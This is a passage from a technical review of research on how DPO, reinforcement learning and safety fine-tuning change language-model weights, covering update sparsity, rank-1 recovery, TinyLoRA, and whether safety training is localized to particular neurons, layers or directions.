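Sasaki and Sato explain sparsity in DPO without referring to singular directions. They begin by treating the model as linear in its weights. The margin of a preference pair, m_i, is the quantity inside σ in the DPO loss, and it is positive when training has shifted the model towards the preferred answer. For a weight change Δθ,

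$$m_i \approx \Phi_i\cdot\Delta\theta, \qquad \Phi_i = \beta\,\big[\nabla\log\pi(y_w\mid x) - \nabla\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\big].$$

Φ_i has one entry for each weight and stays fixed at its value before training. This turns DPO into logistic regression with the vectors Φ_i as its data. If gradient descent takes very small steps, the update after time T is

$$\Delta\theta = \sum_i A_i\,\Phi_i, \qquad A_i = \int_0^T \sigma(-m_i)\,dt.$$

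Each pair therefore pushes the weights in its own direction Φ_i with strength σ(−m_i). This strength is 0.12 for a pair with a margin of 2, but only 0.00005 for one with a margin of 10. The logistic loss never reaches zero, so training keeps widening the margins, and the pairs with the smallest margins eventually supply nearly all the push. An established result on logistic regression implies that the update's direction approaches the one that makes the smallest margin as large as possible. This direction, u*, depends only on the pairs with that smallest margin, called support pairs.

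Sasaki and Sato also bound the number of support pairs:

$$|SV| \le \frac{\lambda_{\max}(K)}{\gamma^2}.$$

Here γ is the smallest margin under the best update of length 1, K is the matrix of dot products between the vectors Φ_i, and λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of K. There are few support pairs if a short update can separate all the pairs clearly. For 100 pairs, the upper bound was 14 support pairs in GPT-2 small and 11 in GPT-2 medium.

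The other source of sparsity is cancellation. The gradient of an answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens. If both answers begin "The capital of Australia is" and then name different cities, those shared opening words contribute the same gradient to both, and the subtraction in Φ_i cancels it. Any words the answers share after they diverge no longer cancel exactly, because they appear in different contexts.

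The theorem combines the two sources of sparsity. If every Φ_i has at most s nonzero entries, then

$$u^* = \sum_{i\in SV}\alpha_i\,\Phi_i \quad\text{has at most}\quad |SV|\times s \quad\text{nonzero entries.}$$

The theorem therefore assumes, rather than proves, that the individual vectors are sparse. Sasaki and Sato acknowledge this and note that the cancellation may disappear when the two answers share no text.

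The limit is also easy to exceed. In Llama-3-8B, about 7.5% of the entries in a representative Φ_i were not near zero. Fourteen support pairs with no such entries in common could involve every weight, and preference datasets often contain tens or hundreds of thousands of pairs.

### How far real DPO training fits the theorem

The theorem requires that some update can rank every pair correctly and that training continues until the direction settles. Ordinary DPO runs may stop well before then. Shiromani twice repeated the public DPO training of OLMo 2 1B, which makes a single pass through 378,301 pairs, and the runs ended with training accuracies of only 63% and 68%.

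In Sasaki and Sato's own measurements, the predicted concentration developed gradually. With 1,000 pairs, the 10% of pairs with the largest A_i held 11% to 12% of the total after one pass, close to an even spread. After three passes, they held 52% in Llama-3-8B and 44% in Mistral-7B. In GPT-2, their share reached 40% to 44% after 1,000 passes. The other 90% of pairs still supplied about half of the total.

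The linear approximation is also doubtful for such long training. In a run of 1,000 passes on GPT-2 medium, the average gap between the log-probabilities of preferred and rejected answers grew from 11.7 to 128.6. Gradients measured before training may be of little use for describing a model that has changed so much.

As evidence that the vectors are sparse, Sasaki and Sato report that more than 90% of the entries in a representative Φ_i were near zero in all five models (124 million to 9 billion weights), compared with 4% to 20% for the SFT gradient. But they do not state how small an entry had to be to count as near zero. Φ_i also includes the factor β, which the SFT gradient lacks. With β at 0.1, a common setting, every DPO entry is ten times smaller before any cancellation. If they used the same fixed cut-off for both methods, part of the difference comes from that scaling.

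The same factor affects their measure of interference between tasks, which was 11 to 35 times lower for DPO than for SFT. Two other results don't depend on β. In GPT-2 medium, Sasaki and Sato identified the 1% of weights with the largest average gradients on the helpfulness data, and another 1% on the harmlessness data. Of the weights in either set, 11% were in both under DPO and 49% under SFT, compared with about 0.5% by chance. Adding the updates for the two tasks together reduced performance by about 0.03 with DPO and 0.10 to 0.11 with SFT. DPO updates do seem to interfere less, though the two tasks still share far more high-gradient weights than expected by chance.

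### Near zero and exactly zero

A near-zero gradient leads to a near-zero change only if the optimizer's steps are proportional to the gradients. The proof assumes plain gradient descent, but DPO training normally uses Adam or a variant, which rescales each weight's gradient. With a common setting, a weight whose gradient stays at one millionth moves about 99% as far as a weight whose gradient stays at one. Only gradients around a hundred-millionth or smaller produce much smaller steps. Most of the near-zero entries in Φ_i could therefore still produce full-sized steps.

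Shiromani's DPO runs fit this expectation. With a 32-bit copy, essentially no weights in the 0.5-billion-weight model stayed unchanged. In a 7-billion-weight model, about 4% did, all in unused vocabulary entries, which receive no gradient. After rounding to bfloat16, the two repeats of OLMo 2's DPO training left 47.8% and 47.9% of weights unchanged, compared with 47.9% in the public model. Rounding alone can produce that sparsity, even when the underlying update isn't sparse.

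Shiromani trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with SFT and with DPO, keeping a 32-bit copy of the weights and using the same data, learning rate, batch size and number of steps. SFT still moved the weights 1.2 to 4 times as far as DPO, depending on the settings. In the 7-billion-weight model, the ratio was about 2.2 at the lower of two learning rates but only 1.1 at the higher one. Cancellation might contribute to this difference even under Adam. If it removes the part of the gradient that stays similar across batches, successive steps would point in the same direction less often and the weights would not travel as far.

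## How few directions carry the gains from reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning usually changes nearly every weight, and its updates have almost full rank. But changing each matrix along a single direction can produce nearly the same improvement in mathematics. Researchers have shown this in two ways. Some train a model normally and then reduce the finished update to one direction per matrix. Others limit the update to a few directions before training starts. Only the first method examines the update that ordinary training makes.

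### Cutting a finished update

Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, took models trained with reinforcement learning and computed the SVD of each matrix's update. They kept only the rank-1 component, enlarged it and added it to the original weights:

$$W' = W + \alpha\, s_1 u_1 z_1^\top, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\|\Delta W\|_F}{s_1}.$$

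The factor α scales the one remaining direction to the size of the full update. In models with 7 to 32 billion weights, trained mostly on mathematics, the rank-1 versions averaged 99.17% of the fully trained models' accuracy.

The figure of over 99% is the rank-1 model's accuracy divided by the fully trained model's, though Cai and colleagues describe it as the share of the gains recovered. If training raises accuracy from 60% to 80%, a rank-1 model that scores 79.2% has 99% of the trained model's accuracy but 96% of its gain. The untrained model would have 75% of the trained model's accuracy. Some rank-1 models matched or beat the fully trained ones, so they recovered the full gain by either measure.

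The result also held outside mathematics, in a model that learned by playing against itself in simple games such as Kuhn poker (played with three cards). Its win rate against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite rose from 3% early in training to 65%, and the rank-1 version won 62%.

### One strong direction in a full-rank update

These results are compatible with the nearly full ranks that Mukherjee and colleagues measured, because rank counts the nonzero singular values regardless of their size. An update with one singular value of 5 and one hundred singular values of 1 has rank 101. Its squared norm, or energy, is the sum of the squared singular values, 25 + 100 = 125. The strongest direction has 20% of the energy, and it has to grow by a factor of √125 / 5, or about 2.24, to match the norm of the whole update.

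Real updates are less concentrated than this. Cai and colleagues measured an update from DAPO, a variant of GRPO without a KL penalty. The update's rank-1 component had 19.3% of its norm, or about 4% of its energy (the squared norm), so α is about 5.

The test therefore adds the first component at about five times its strength in the trained model. At that strength, the component alone is enough to produce the gain. It was much weaker in the trained model, where other components may have supplied part of the improvement. The next few components, each tested alone, also improved reasoning substantially, though less than the first. When Cai and colleagues varied the first component's strength, accuracy peaked at about 70% of the full update's norm, which for the DAPO model would still be more than three times the component's original strength.

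### Why SFT updates fail the same test

Cai and colleagues ran the same test on other kinds of training and concluded that rank-1 recovery is characteristic of reinforcement learning. The last three columns give MATH-500 accuracy as a percentage of the fully trained model's accuracy.

| Training | Average norm of update | Strongest direction only | Strongest 10% of directions | Strongest 90% of directions |
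|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DPO | 0.79 | 62.3% | 74.5% | 93.3% |
| On-policy distillation | 1.46 | 56.4% | 71.5% | 89.3% |
| SFT | 10.75 | 2.5% | 4.0% | 46.8% |
| Distillation on fixed answers | 21.24 | 1.5% | 3.0% | 23.3% |

The size of the updates could explain much of this pattern, since accuracy falls as the norm rises across the five rows. The SFT update was about a thousand times as large as the DAPO update, and α concentrates all of that size in one direction. The resulting model solved at most 2.5% of the problems. The untrained model, Qwen3-8B-Base, could almost certainly do better, since it reached 62% after the first twentieth of DAPO training. So the enlarged SFT component seems to have broken the model rather than just failed to carry the gain.

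A fairer comparison would add the SFT component at a range of smaller strengths, or compare SFT and reinforcement-learning updates of the same size. The results show that one direction can be enough after reinforcement learning, but without such a comparison they are weak evidence that SFT spreads its gains over more directions.

### Twenty tokens of an answer

One direction may be enough because the model's answers need to change in only a few places. Cai and colleagues fed the RL-trained model's solutions to the base model and checked at each token whether the base model would have chosen the same one. Its choices differed much less often than they did for solutions from SFT models. The differences were often at words that open an answer, such as "Alright", or signal a change of course, such as "But" and "Wait".

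They then gave the base model the first 20 tokens of the rank-1 model's solutions, roughly the first sentence, and let it finish them. Its accuracy came close to that of the fully trained model. Evidently the base model could already do most of the mathematics once an answer had started the right way. One direction per matrix could plausibly be enough to change how a model starts its answers, since that is a simple habit. If so, rank-1 recovery might fail when training has to teach a model facts or skills it lacks.

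### Forecasting the rest of a training run

Cai and colleagues also report that the rank-1 component follows a nearly straight path during training. They used a regression to predict the model's accuracy at each checkpoint from that checkpoint's u₁, the component's output direction. The average R² was 0.914, where 1 is a perfect fit.

This is weak evidence for a straight path. The regression can weight thousands of coordinates of u₁ to match accuracy at far fewer checkpoints, so it can fit almost anything. With 100 checkpoints and 4,096 coordinates, even random vectors would typically give an R² of about 0.98. The measure still seems informative, because adding the rank-1 updates of only the best-fitting matrices worked better than adding those of only the worst-fitting ones.

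Predicting final accuracy from early checkpoints is a better test. AlphaRL fits a line relating the enlarged component to accuracy at those checkpoints, then extends the line to the fully trained model. The table gives average scores on six benchmarks for Qwen3-8B-Base, with the prediction based on the first 40% of training.

| Algorithm | After 40% of training | With the forecast | Fully trained | Share of the remaining gain |
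|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 46.3 | 53.3 | 53.4 | 99% |
| GRPO | 45.3 | 49.4 | 51.5 | 66% |
| RLOO | 46.4 | 48.5 | 50.8 | 47% |

The forecast helped with all three algorithms, so the direction of early training roughly predicts the direction of later training. Cai and colleagues describe the result as a speed-up of up to 2.5 times with over 96% of the final performance. The 96% is a share of final accuracy, and the RLOO model already had 91% of its final accuracy before the forecast.

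The method also has a practical problem. It expresses accuracy as a fraction of the fully trained model's accuracy, which a developer who stops training early would not know, so they would have to guess how far to extend the line.

### What the rest of the update does

The strongest direction holds only a small part of the energy, so the test discards most of the update. Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, checked how this affects abilities other than mathematics. They reduced the updates of five trained models to the enlarged rank-1 component and compared scores before and after.

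| Model | Following instructions (IFEval) | Knowledge (MMLU) | Harder knowledge questions (MMLU-Pro) | Safety (SafetyBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-R1 | 78.2 → 74.6 | 74.3 → 71.2 | 52.9 → 49.6 | 77.4 → 73.2 |
| DeepMath-Zero-7B | 38.7 → 31.6 | 78.0 → 74.8 | 60.1 → 57.2 | 82.3 → 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-DAPO | 53.4 → 46.7 | 86.5 → 83.4 | 68.3 → 64.5 | 86.6 → 82.2 |
| Qwen3-8B-DAPO-Math | 52.0 → 55.0 | 76.6 → 73.9 | 62.4 → 58.9 | 54.9 → 51.1 |
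| Llama3.1-8B-Thinking-R1 | 60.9 → 57.7 | 61.5 → 67.8 | 35.4 → 41.9 | 45.2 → 66.1 |

In the first four models, 15 of the 16 scores fell by about 3 to 7 points. Many of the drops are not much larger than the measurement error, but so many drops are unlikely to be chance. SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions, so its scores measure whether a model recognises safe answers rather than how it behaves.

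The enlarged rank-1 component must have lowered the SafetyBench score to 73.2, since Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, apparently the starting point of Qwen2.5-7B-R1, scored 78.3 with no update. Ye and colleagues conclude that the discarded components preserve knowledge, safety and instruction-following, but the original model never had those components, so losing them can't explain the drop. In the fully trained model, either the rank-1 component was too weak to lower the score or the rest of the update offset its effect. Adding only that component, at its original strength, would help to tell these explanations apart.

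The exception is Llama3.1-8B-Thinking-R1, which improved on everything but following instructions. Its developer trained it with SFT, then GRPO, then SFT again. Ye and colleagues suggest that SFT had damaged the model's other abilities and that the cut removed some of the damage. They caution that such a cut may not preserve the reasoning gains.

Ye and colleagues give two arguments about the structure of these updates, and neither settles much. They argue that the weaker components are not noise, because after the first singular value the rest decline smoothly and almost in a straight line. The singular values of a large square matrix of random numbers decline in much the same way. They also explain the importance of one direction by pointing out that each token contributes a rank-1 gradient,

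$$\nabla_W = \delta\, x^\top,$$

where x is the layer's input and δ is the gradient with respect to its output. This is true of SFT as well, and a sum of many different rank-1 matrices can have full rank. One direction would dominate only if the contributions of many tokens were similar.

In another experiment, Ye and colleagues cut the update to rank 1 every 10 steps during GRPO training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM8K. Training rewards were clearly lower than with ordinary GRPO, but test accuracy was only slightly lower, and SafetyBench scores dropped markedly. The researchers infer that ordinary training partly overfits to its training questions. They could test this directly by scoring models trained with and without the rank cut in the same way on training and test questions.

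### Restricting the update from the start

LoRA limits the rank of an update before training begins, because it trains only a low-rank addition to each frozen weight matrix. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026) cites an early result in which training 37.7 million parameters worked about as well as training all 175 billion of GPT-3's on tasks such as writing database queries.

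The idea that fine-tuning needs few directions is older than LoRA. In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020), Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta restricted training to

$$\theta = \theta_0 + Pz,$$

where θ₀ is the original model, P is a fixed random matrix and z is a short vector of trained numbers. The intrinsic dimension of a task is the length of the shortest z that reaches a chosen share, often 90%, of the performance of full training. They found that it was low for pretrained language models on common language tasks. Their training was supervised, so reinforcement learning is not the only kind of fine-tuning that can succeed with few directions.

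*LoRA Without Regret*, published in 2025 by the AI developer Thinking Machines, found that reinforcement learning with rank-1 LoRA brought Llama-3.1-8B to about the same peak accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems as training all its weights. The company chose Llama over Qwen because Qwen's pretraining data included material meant to improve its mathematics.

Thinking Machines then trained Qwen3-8B-Base on DeepMath, a larger and harder set of problems. When each run used its best learning rate, LoRA at different ranks progressed almost identically to full training and scored similarly on AIME problems that were not in the training data. In both cases, the model's solutions grew longer and it began to backtrack and check its work.

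LoRA matched full training only under certain conditions. Its best learning rate was about 10 times that of full training. It also had to be applied to the MLP layers, since applying it only to attention worked worse even with as many trained parameters. In SFT, low-rank LoRA fell behind once the data exceeded what it could store.

### The information in a reward

Thinking Machines expected low ranks to be enough because a reward carries little information. For one answer y to a prompt x, a basic policy-gradient algorithm computes

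$$G = A\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x),$$

where A is the advantage. Once the model has written its answer, the gradient on the right doesn't depend on how the answer will be scored. Only A does. If A can take B different values, the information that G provides about the scoring rule R is therefore limited:

$$I(G;R\mid\text{training so far}) \le H(A) \le \log_2 B.$$

A reward that only marks an answer right or wrong provides about one bit of information per answer. Thinking Machines trained on about 10,000 MATH problems with 32 answers each, so the rewards provided about 320,000 bits. Rank-1 LoRA for Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million trainable parameters. Earlier work found that neural networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, which would give this LoRA a capacity of about 6 million bits. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) provides roughly one bit per token, so a thousand-token answer could supply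 about a thousand times as much information as a reward.

This explains why a small adapter could have enough capacity, but it doesn't limit the rank of an update or how many weights it changes. The gradient in the formula can involve every weight, so a single bit of reward can still cause a full-rank change. Enough capacity also doesn't guarantee that training will find good values. Thinking Machines notes that the estimate may apply only to policy-gradient methods, since other kinds of reinforcement learning could extract more information from each attempt.

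### Training a handful of numbers

If 320,000 bits is an upper limit, much less than rank-1 LoRA might be enough. Morris and colleagues tested this with a method called TinyLoRA, the source of the 13-number result for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It computes

$$W' = W + U\Sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{k} v_i P_i\Big)V^\top,$$

where U, Σ and V come from the two strongest singular components of W. Each P_i is a fixed random 2 by 2 matrix, and training changes only the numbers v_i. Many matrices can share the same v_i, so the whole model can have as few as one trained number. In that case the random matrices fix a single direction through the space of all the weights, and training decides only which way to move along it and how far.

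Training even one number changes matrices throughout the network, so the update is neither sparse nor localized. The update also lies entirely within the strongest directions of each matrix, which Zhu and colleagues' three-gate theory predicts reinforcement learning will avoid.

Morris and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 models on difficult mathematics problems with GRPO. The table gives average scores on six benchmarks.

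| Model | Numbers trained | Untrained score | Score with few numbers | Score with all weights trained | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B-Instruct | 16 | 32.7 | 37.1 | 48.0 | 29% |
| 3B-Instruct | 252 | 32.7 | 45.0 | 48.0 | 80% |
| 7B-Instruct | 13 | 40.3 | 50.1 | 55.2 | 66% |
| 7B-Instruct | 196 | 40.3 | 53.2 | 55.2 | 87% |
| Math-7B | 196 | 37.2 | 43.7 | 59.5 | 29% |
| Math-7B | 392 | 37.2 | 52.8 | 59.5 | 70% |

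Larger models needed fewer trained parameters to get close to their best performance. Morris and colleagues suggest that the models already contain the necessary knowledge and that training only needs to change their style, for instance by making their solutions longer. This fits the finding that 20 opening tokens can supply most of the gain from full training.

Reinforcement learning still outperformed SFT when Morris and colleagues trained more than 13 numbers. Training 120 numbers gave 95% accuracy on GSM8K with reinforcement learning and 84% with SFT. They explain this by saying that rewards single out what makes an answer correct, while imitation also requires learning details that don't matter.

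The model's starting accuracy is uncertain. If it was 76%, both methods helped, but if it was 88.2%, SFT made the model worse. The two methods also trained on different answers, with SFT using given solutions and reinforcement learning using the model's own. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that SFT on the model's own answers might give different results.

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, report a result that helps to separate these explanations. They trained TinyLoRA with on-policy distillation, which, like reinforcement learning, trains on the model's own answers. On mathematics, this produced rewards about 10% higher than direct reinforcement learning after the same number of steps, even though the teacher's feedback on every token carries far more information than a single reward. Feedback therefore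 does not need to be low in information for training with few parameters to succeed, and using the model's own answers may matter more.

### A sufficient update and the usual one

Success with 13 trained parameters shows that changing a model's weights along a few directions can improve it. Full training may still change the weights very differently, since nothing constrains it to a low-rank update if a higher-rank one works equally well.

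Ye and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with rank-1 LoRA and compared the resulting update with the rank-1 component from full training. The overall similarity was close to zero. The output directions (u₁) agreed more than the input directions, perhaps because a layer's inputs vary more with the text. Since both rank-1 updates can improve performance on mathematics, many different low-rank updates probably work.

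TinyLoRA supports the same conclusion, because its directions are largely random and still contain useful updates. Similarly, Adewuyi and colleagues found that updating almost any random 1% of the weights was enough. Both results show that a small update can work, but they don't measure what ordinary training does.

### Other models and tasks

Much of the evidence for very small updates comes from Qwen models solving mathematics problems. Morris and colleagues found that Llama models typically needed about 10 times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to do equally well, and that Llama barely improved with fewer than five parameters. They mention that Qwen may have seen similar problems during pretraining.

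*How Low Can You Go* (Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues, 2026) tested TinyLoRA on ten models from four families. Training four parameters with GRPO raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500 by 6.9 points, training 256 raised it by 16.9, and LoRA with 81 million raised it by 28.5. On Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, training up to four parameters never gained more than 1.9 points. Large gains from a handful of parameters therefore seem to be mostly a property of Qwen, whereas rank-1 LoRA, which trains millions of parameters, has worked on both Llama and Qwen.

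Kulkarni and colleagues also replaced GRPO with Bayesian optimization, which tries a setting of the trained numbers, counts how many problems the model solves, and uses a statistical model of past results to choose the next setting. With four numbers, it raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by 10.3 points, more than GRPO did. Finding a small useful update evidently doesn't require the gradients of reinforcement learning. The advantage disappeared at eight numbers for this model, and with 256 the search did worse than GRPO.

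Zhu, Alur and Kang extended the tests to programming, general-knowledge reasoning and translating questions into database queries, as well as mathematics. They used tiny updates to prove lower limits on how well a trained model will do on new questions. With many sampled answers per question and rewards between 0 and 1, their bound is approximately

$$\text{accuracy on new questions} \ge \text{training accuracy} - \sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2 + 2\ln C + \ln(2/\delta)}{2m}},$$

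where C is the number of bits needed to describe the update, m is the number of training questions and δ is the chance that the bound fails. An update that takes few bits to describe has little room to memorise its training questions.

For example, thirteen 16-bit numbers take 208 bits. With 10,000 training questions and a 5% chance that the bound fails, the guaranteed accuracy is about 9 percentage points below the training accuracy. For a rank-1 LoRA update stored as 3 million 16-bit numbers, the bound would subtract far more than 100 points, so it would provide no guarantee.

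To get a strong model with a short description, Zhu, Alur and Kang first trained a teacher with reinforcement learning and ordinary LoRA. They then distilled it into a TinyLoRA student and rounded the student's trained numbers to a few allowed values. The students kept 84% to 97% of their teachers' accuracy. Their guaranteed accuracy was 9% to 51% above the base model's in the four domains, so at least part of the improvement must carry over to new questions of the same kind. These results show that a tiny update can hold the improvement in several domains, but because the students learned from teachers with far more trained numbers, they don't show that reinforcement learning could have found such an update without the larger teacher.

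## Whether safety training has its own place in the weights

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, and researchers have looked for a part of the model that carries its effect. If certain neurons, layers or directions were responsible only for refusal, developers could protect them while fine-tuning the model for other work. *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that about 5% of a model's neurons can restore most of the effect of safety training. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) looked for directions in the weights that serve safety alone and found none. These findings can both be right because the two papers tested different properties.

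### Sufficient, necessary and exclusive parts

A part of a model is *sufficient* for a behaviour if adding it to a model that lacks the behaviour produces the behaviour, *necessary* if removing or replacing it makes the behaviour disappear, and *exclusive* if it does nothing else.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains why part of a model can be sufficient for a behavior without being necessary, or the reverse. Suppose component C produces a refusal only when A and B are both active. Switching off either one stops the refusal, so each is necessary. But if both are off, restoring only one doesn't bring the refusal back, so neither is sufficient. If C needs only A or B, each is sufficient and neither is necessary. Real models contain such backups. When researchers disable certain attention heads, other heads take over much of their function, which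 makes the disabled heads look less important than they were.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes strong evidence for a circuit as a combination of results, including that patching restores the behaviour, ablation (disabling the part) destroys it, and the effect carries over to new examples. Even together, these results would not show that the part is used only for that behaviour. The output layer, for example, is necessary for refusals, but also for everything else the model writes.

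### Neurons that restore safety

Chen and colleagues used SFT to train Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B on conversations, then used DPO to train them on preferences for harmless answers. The training method multiplied each neuron's activation by a learned number and left the original weights unchanged. They ranked the neurons by how much their activations differed between the SFT and DPO models on the same text, and called the top 20,000 "safety neurons". These make up 5.7% of the neurons in Llama 2, 4.4% in Mistral and 2.9% in Gemma.

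To test these neurons, they copied the neurons' activations from the DPO model into the SFT model at every token as the SFT model wrote answers. A separate model scored the answers for harm, with lower scores meaning safer answers. The table gives results on two sets of prompts.

| Model | Prompts | SFT | SFT with safety neurons patched | DPO | Share of DPO's improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
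| Llama 2 | BeaverTails | −2.4 | −12.0 | −11.8 | 102% |
| Llama 2 | HarmBench | 5.0 | −8.0 | −11.0 | 81% |
| Mistral | BeaverTails | −7.6 | −13.3 | −13.5 | 97% |
| Mistral | HarmBench | 3.7 | −4.3 | −6.1 | 82% |
| Gemma | BeaverTails | −8.2 | −12.6 | −13.6 | 81% |
| Gemma | HarmBench | 1.0 | −8.1 | −11.9 | 71% |

Chen and colleagues report that the patch restores over 90% of DPO's safety, but that figure compares final scores. The patch recovered between 67% and 104% of DPO's improvement over SFT across four sets of prompts. Patching 20,000 random neurons, with the same number in each layer, had no effect.

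This is good evidence that the safety neurons are sufficient for most of DPO's effect. It is weaker evidence that they had a special role before training, because Chen and colleagues chose the neurons whose activations had changed most. The training could only rescale MLP neurons, so the experiment could not find changes in attention weights. Unlike GPT-2's toxic neurons, the safety neurons promote tokens such as food terms, conjunctions and closing brackets.

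Many of the safety neurons were also among those that changed most when Chen and colleagues trained the same models to be more helpful. Ranking neurons by how much they changed gave a much less similar order when the models were trained on reasoning or information extraction.

They then copied the activations of the roughly 15,000 neurons that safety and helpfulness shared from the helpful model into the safe one. In Llama 2, the answers became more helpful and the harm score rose by 9.7, about as much as DPO had lowered it. This also suggests that the safe activations of these neurons are necessary for safety. But the replacement activations came from a model trained for a competing goal, so they may have pushed the model toward harmful answers. Copying them from the SFT model would be a fairer test.

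### Transplanted weights and patched layers

In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) copied weights between models rather than activations, because activations can carry changes forward from earlier layers. Their largest test used the safety-trained RealSafe-R1-7B and the model it was trained from. They selected 100 harmful requests that the safety-trained model refused and the original answered, and used 100 harmless requests to test for excessive refusals.

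| Weights copied into the original model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| All attention weights | 8 | 2 |
| All MLP weights | 61 | 33 |
| First half of the layers | 24 | 4 |
| Second half of the layers | 44 | 7 |
| MLP weights in layers 8–11 | 13 | 1 |

Zong and colleagues conclude that refusal depends mainly on MLP weights. However, this architecture has about seven times as many MLP weights as attention weights, close to the 61-to-8 ratio of refusals. They did not compare equal numbers of weights, so the result doesn't show that an MLP weight matters more than an attention weight. The MLP weights also caused many unwanted refusals, so their effect isn't limited to refusing harmful requests.

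The effect of copying one set of weights also depends on which others are copied. Copying every weight would reproduce the safe model, which refused all 100 requests. Copying the attention weights and the MLP weights separately produced at most 69 refusals in total, so at least 31 refusals required some combination of weights. The MLP weights in layers 16–19 produced at most 7 refusals alone, but copying them together with the MLP weights in layers 8–11 raised the total from 13 to 29.

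The evidence for a particular depth is weak. Layers 8–11 were the best of the seven blocks of MLP weights, but layers 20–23 did almost as well, with 11 refusals. In the RealSafe pair, copying the second half of the layers worked better than copying the first. But in a second pair of models, based on Llama-3.1-8B, copying the first half restored 18 of 30 refusals on one benchmark, while copying the second half restored none.

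*Alignment is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025) also points to the middle layers. The experiment used the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B and 80 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Chaudhury replaced one layer's activations in the base model with those from the tuned model, then measured how far the log-probability of the preferred answer exceeded that of the rejected one. The effect was concentrated around layer 8 of 16.

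This suggests that the tuned model's activations at that depth are enough to shift the preference. It doesn't show that training mainly changed layer 8, since those activations also carry changes from earlier layers. Chaudhury also ran a regression to predict the effect from how far each layer's activations had moved. Only layer 8 had a nonzero coefficient, and it was negative (−0.18), so larger movements there went with smaller gains. The paper describes the tuning as DPO in one place and supervised in another, so the result may not be specific to preference training.

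### An update that responds to unsafe inputs

Safety training might change layers that other tasks also use and still affect little besides refusals, if its weight update mainly affected how the model processes harmful requests. Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) tested this in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* with small transformers trained on an artificial language. Each input combined an operation with a string, and only some combinations counted as unsafe, much as "design a bicycle" is harmless but "design a bomb" is not. They used SFT, DPO or unlearning (training against unwanted answers) to make the models give an empty answer to unsafe inputs.

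They then used SVD to split the update to the first matrix of late MLP layers into pieces, each with an input direction z_i that triggers it and an output direction u_i. Unsafe inputs triggered the strongest pieces much more than safe inputs did, and the effect for safe inputs was close to zero. As a result, activations for safe and unsafe inputs formed separate clusters.

Jain and colleagues also found that the output directions u_i lay largely outside the original matrix's range, the set of outputs it could produce. Part of this is expected by chance, because this matrix has four times as many outputs as inputs in a standard transformer, so a random direction would have at least 87% of its length outside the range. The comparison with ordinary fine-tuning is better evidence, since those updates lay outside the range to a smaller extent.

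In another test, they added the update to the original weights at different strengths. Scaling it beyond its trained size made the SFT model safer while preserving its performance on safe inputs. The update as a whole therefore affects little besides safety, at least in this artificial language.

Llama 2 and Llama 3 showed similar clusters on 500 natural-language instructions. But those tests compared pretrained models with their chat versions, whose training covered much more than safety, so the tests cannot isolate the effect of safety training.

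### Looking for directions that serve safety alone

Ponkshe and colleagues tested whether some directions in the weights serve safety alone, using five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion weights. They found the strongest output directions of the update that turned each base model into its aligned version, then repeated the analysis with models they had tuned only on safe answers. If those directions served safety alone, later training on harmful answers should use them more than training on mathematics does.

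To test this, they fine-tuned the aligned models further and kept only the part of each new update that lay along the chosen directions:

$$\Delta W_{\text{kept}} = U_k U_k^\top\,\Delta W,$$

where the columns of U_k are the k strongest directions. This kept about the same share of the squared norm for harmful and mathematical updates. The chosen directions did affect behaviour more than random ones, but they amplified both kinds of training.

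In one experiment, Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained on mathematics mixed with 20% harmful answers. The model began with 47% accuracy on GSM8K and a harmfulness score of 1.55 on a 1–5 scale. Keeping the strongest half of the possible directions gave 55% accuracy and a harmfulness score of 1.80, compared with 52% and 1.68 for the same number of random directions. Removing the strongest directions did not help separate the two effects either, because accuracy fell faster than it did with random removal, while harmfulness fell at about the same rate.

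They also found that harmful and mathematical updates overlapped with each other more than harmful updates overlapped with the alignment update. This is weaker evidence than the projection results, because the harmful and mathematical fine-tuning started from the same aligned model. Altaf found that two updates from the same starting model can be similar even when one run has learned no preferences. The projection results also held for models that had learned safety through DPO alone and for individual layers.

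Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report a more positive result in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*. They used LoRA to train models to refuse harmful requests. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this cut the rate of harmful answers to one set of adversarial prompts from 18.3% to 0.45%, while accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test fell only from 54.5% to 53.5%. Training all the weights on the same data cut MMLU accuracy to 9.3%, and they found that models trained this way often refused harmless requests.

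Mou and colleagues suggest that LoRA preserved other abilities because its update was nearly at right angles to the main directions of the original weights. They compared the update's eight strongest input directions with those of the original weights. The largest similarities were typically below 0.1 with LoRA and above 0.4 with full training.

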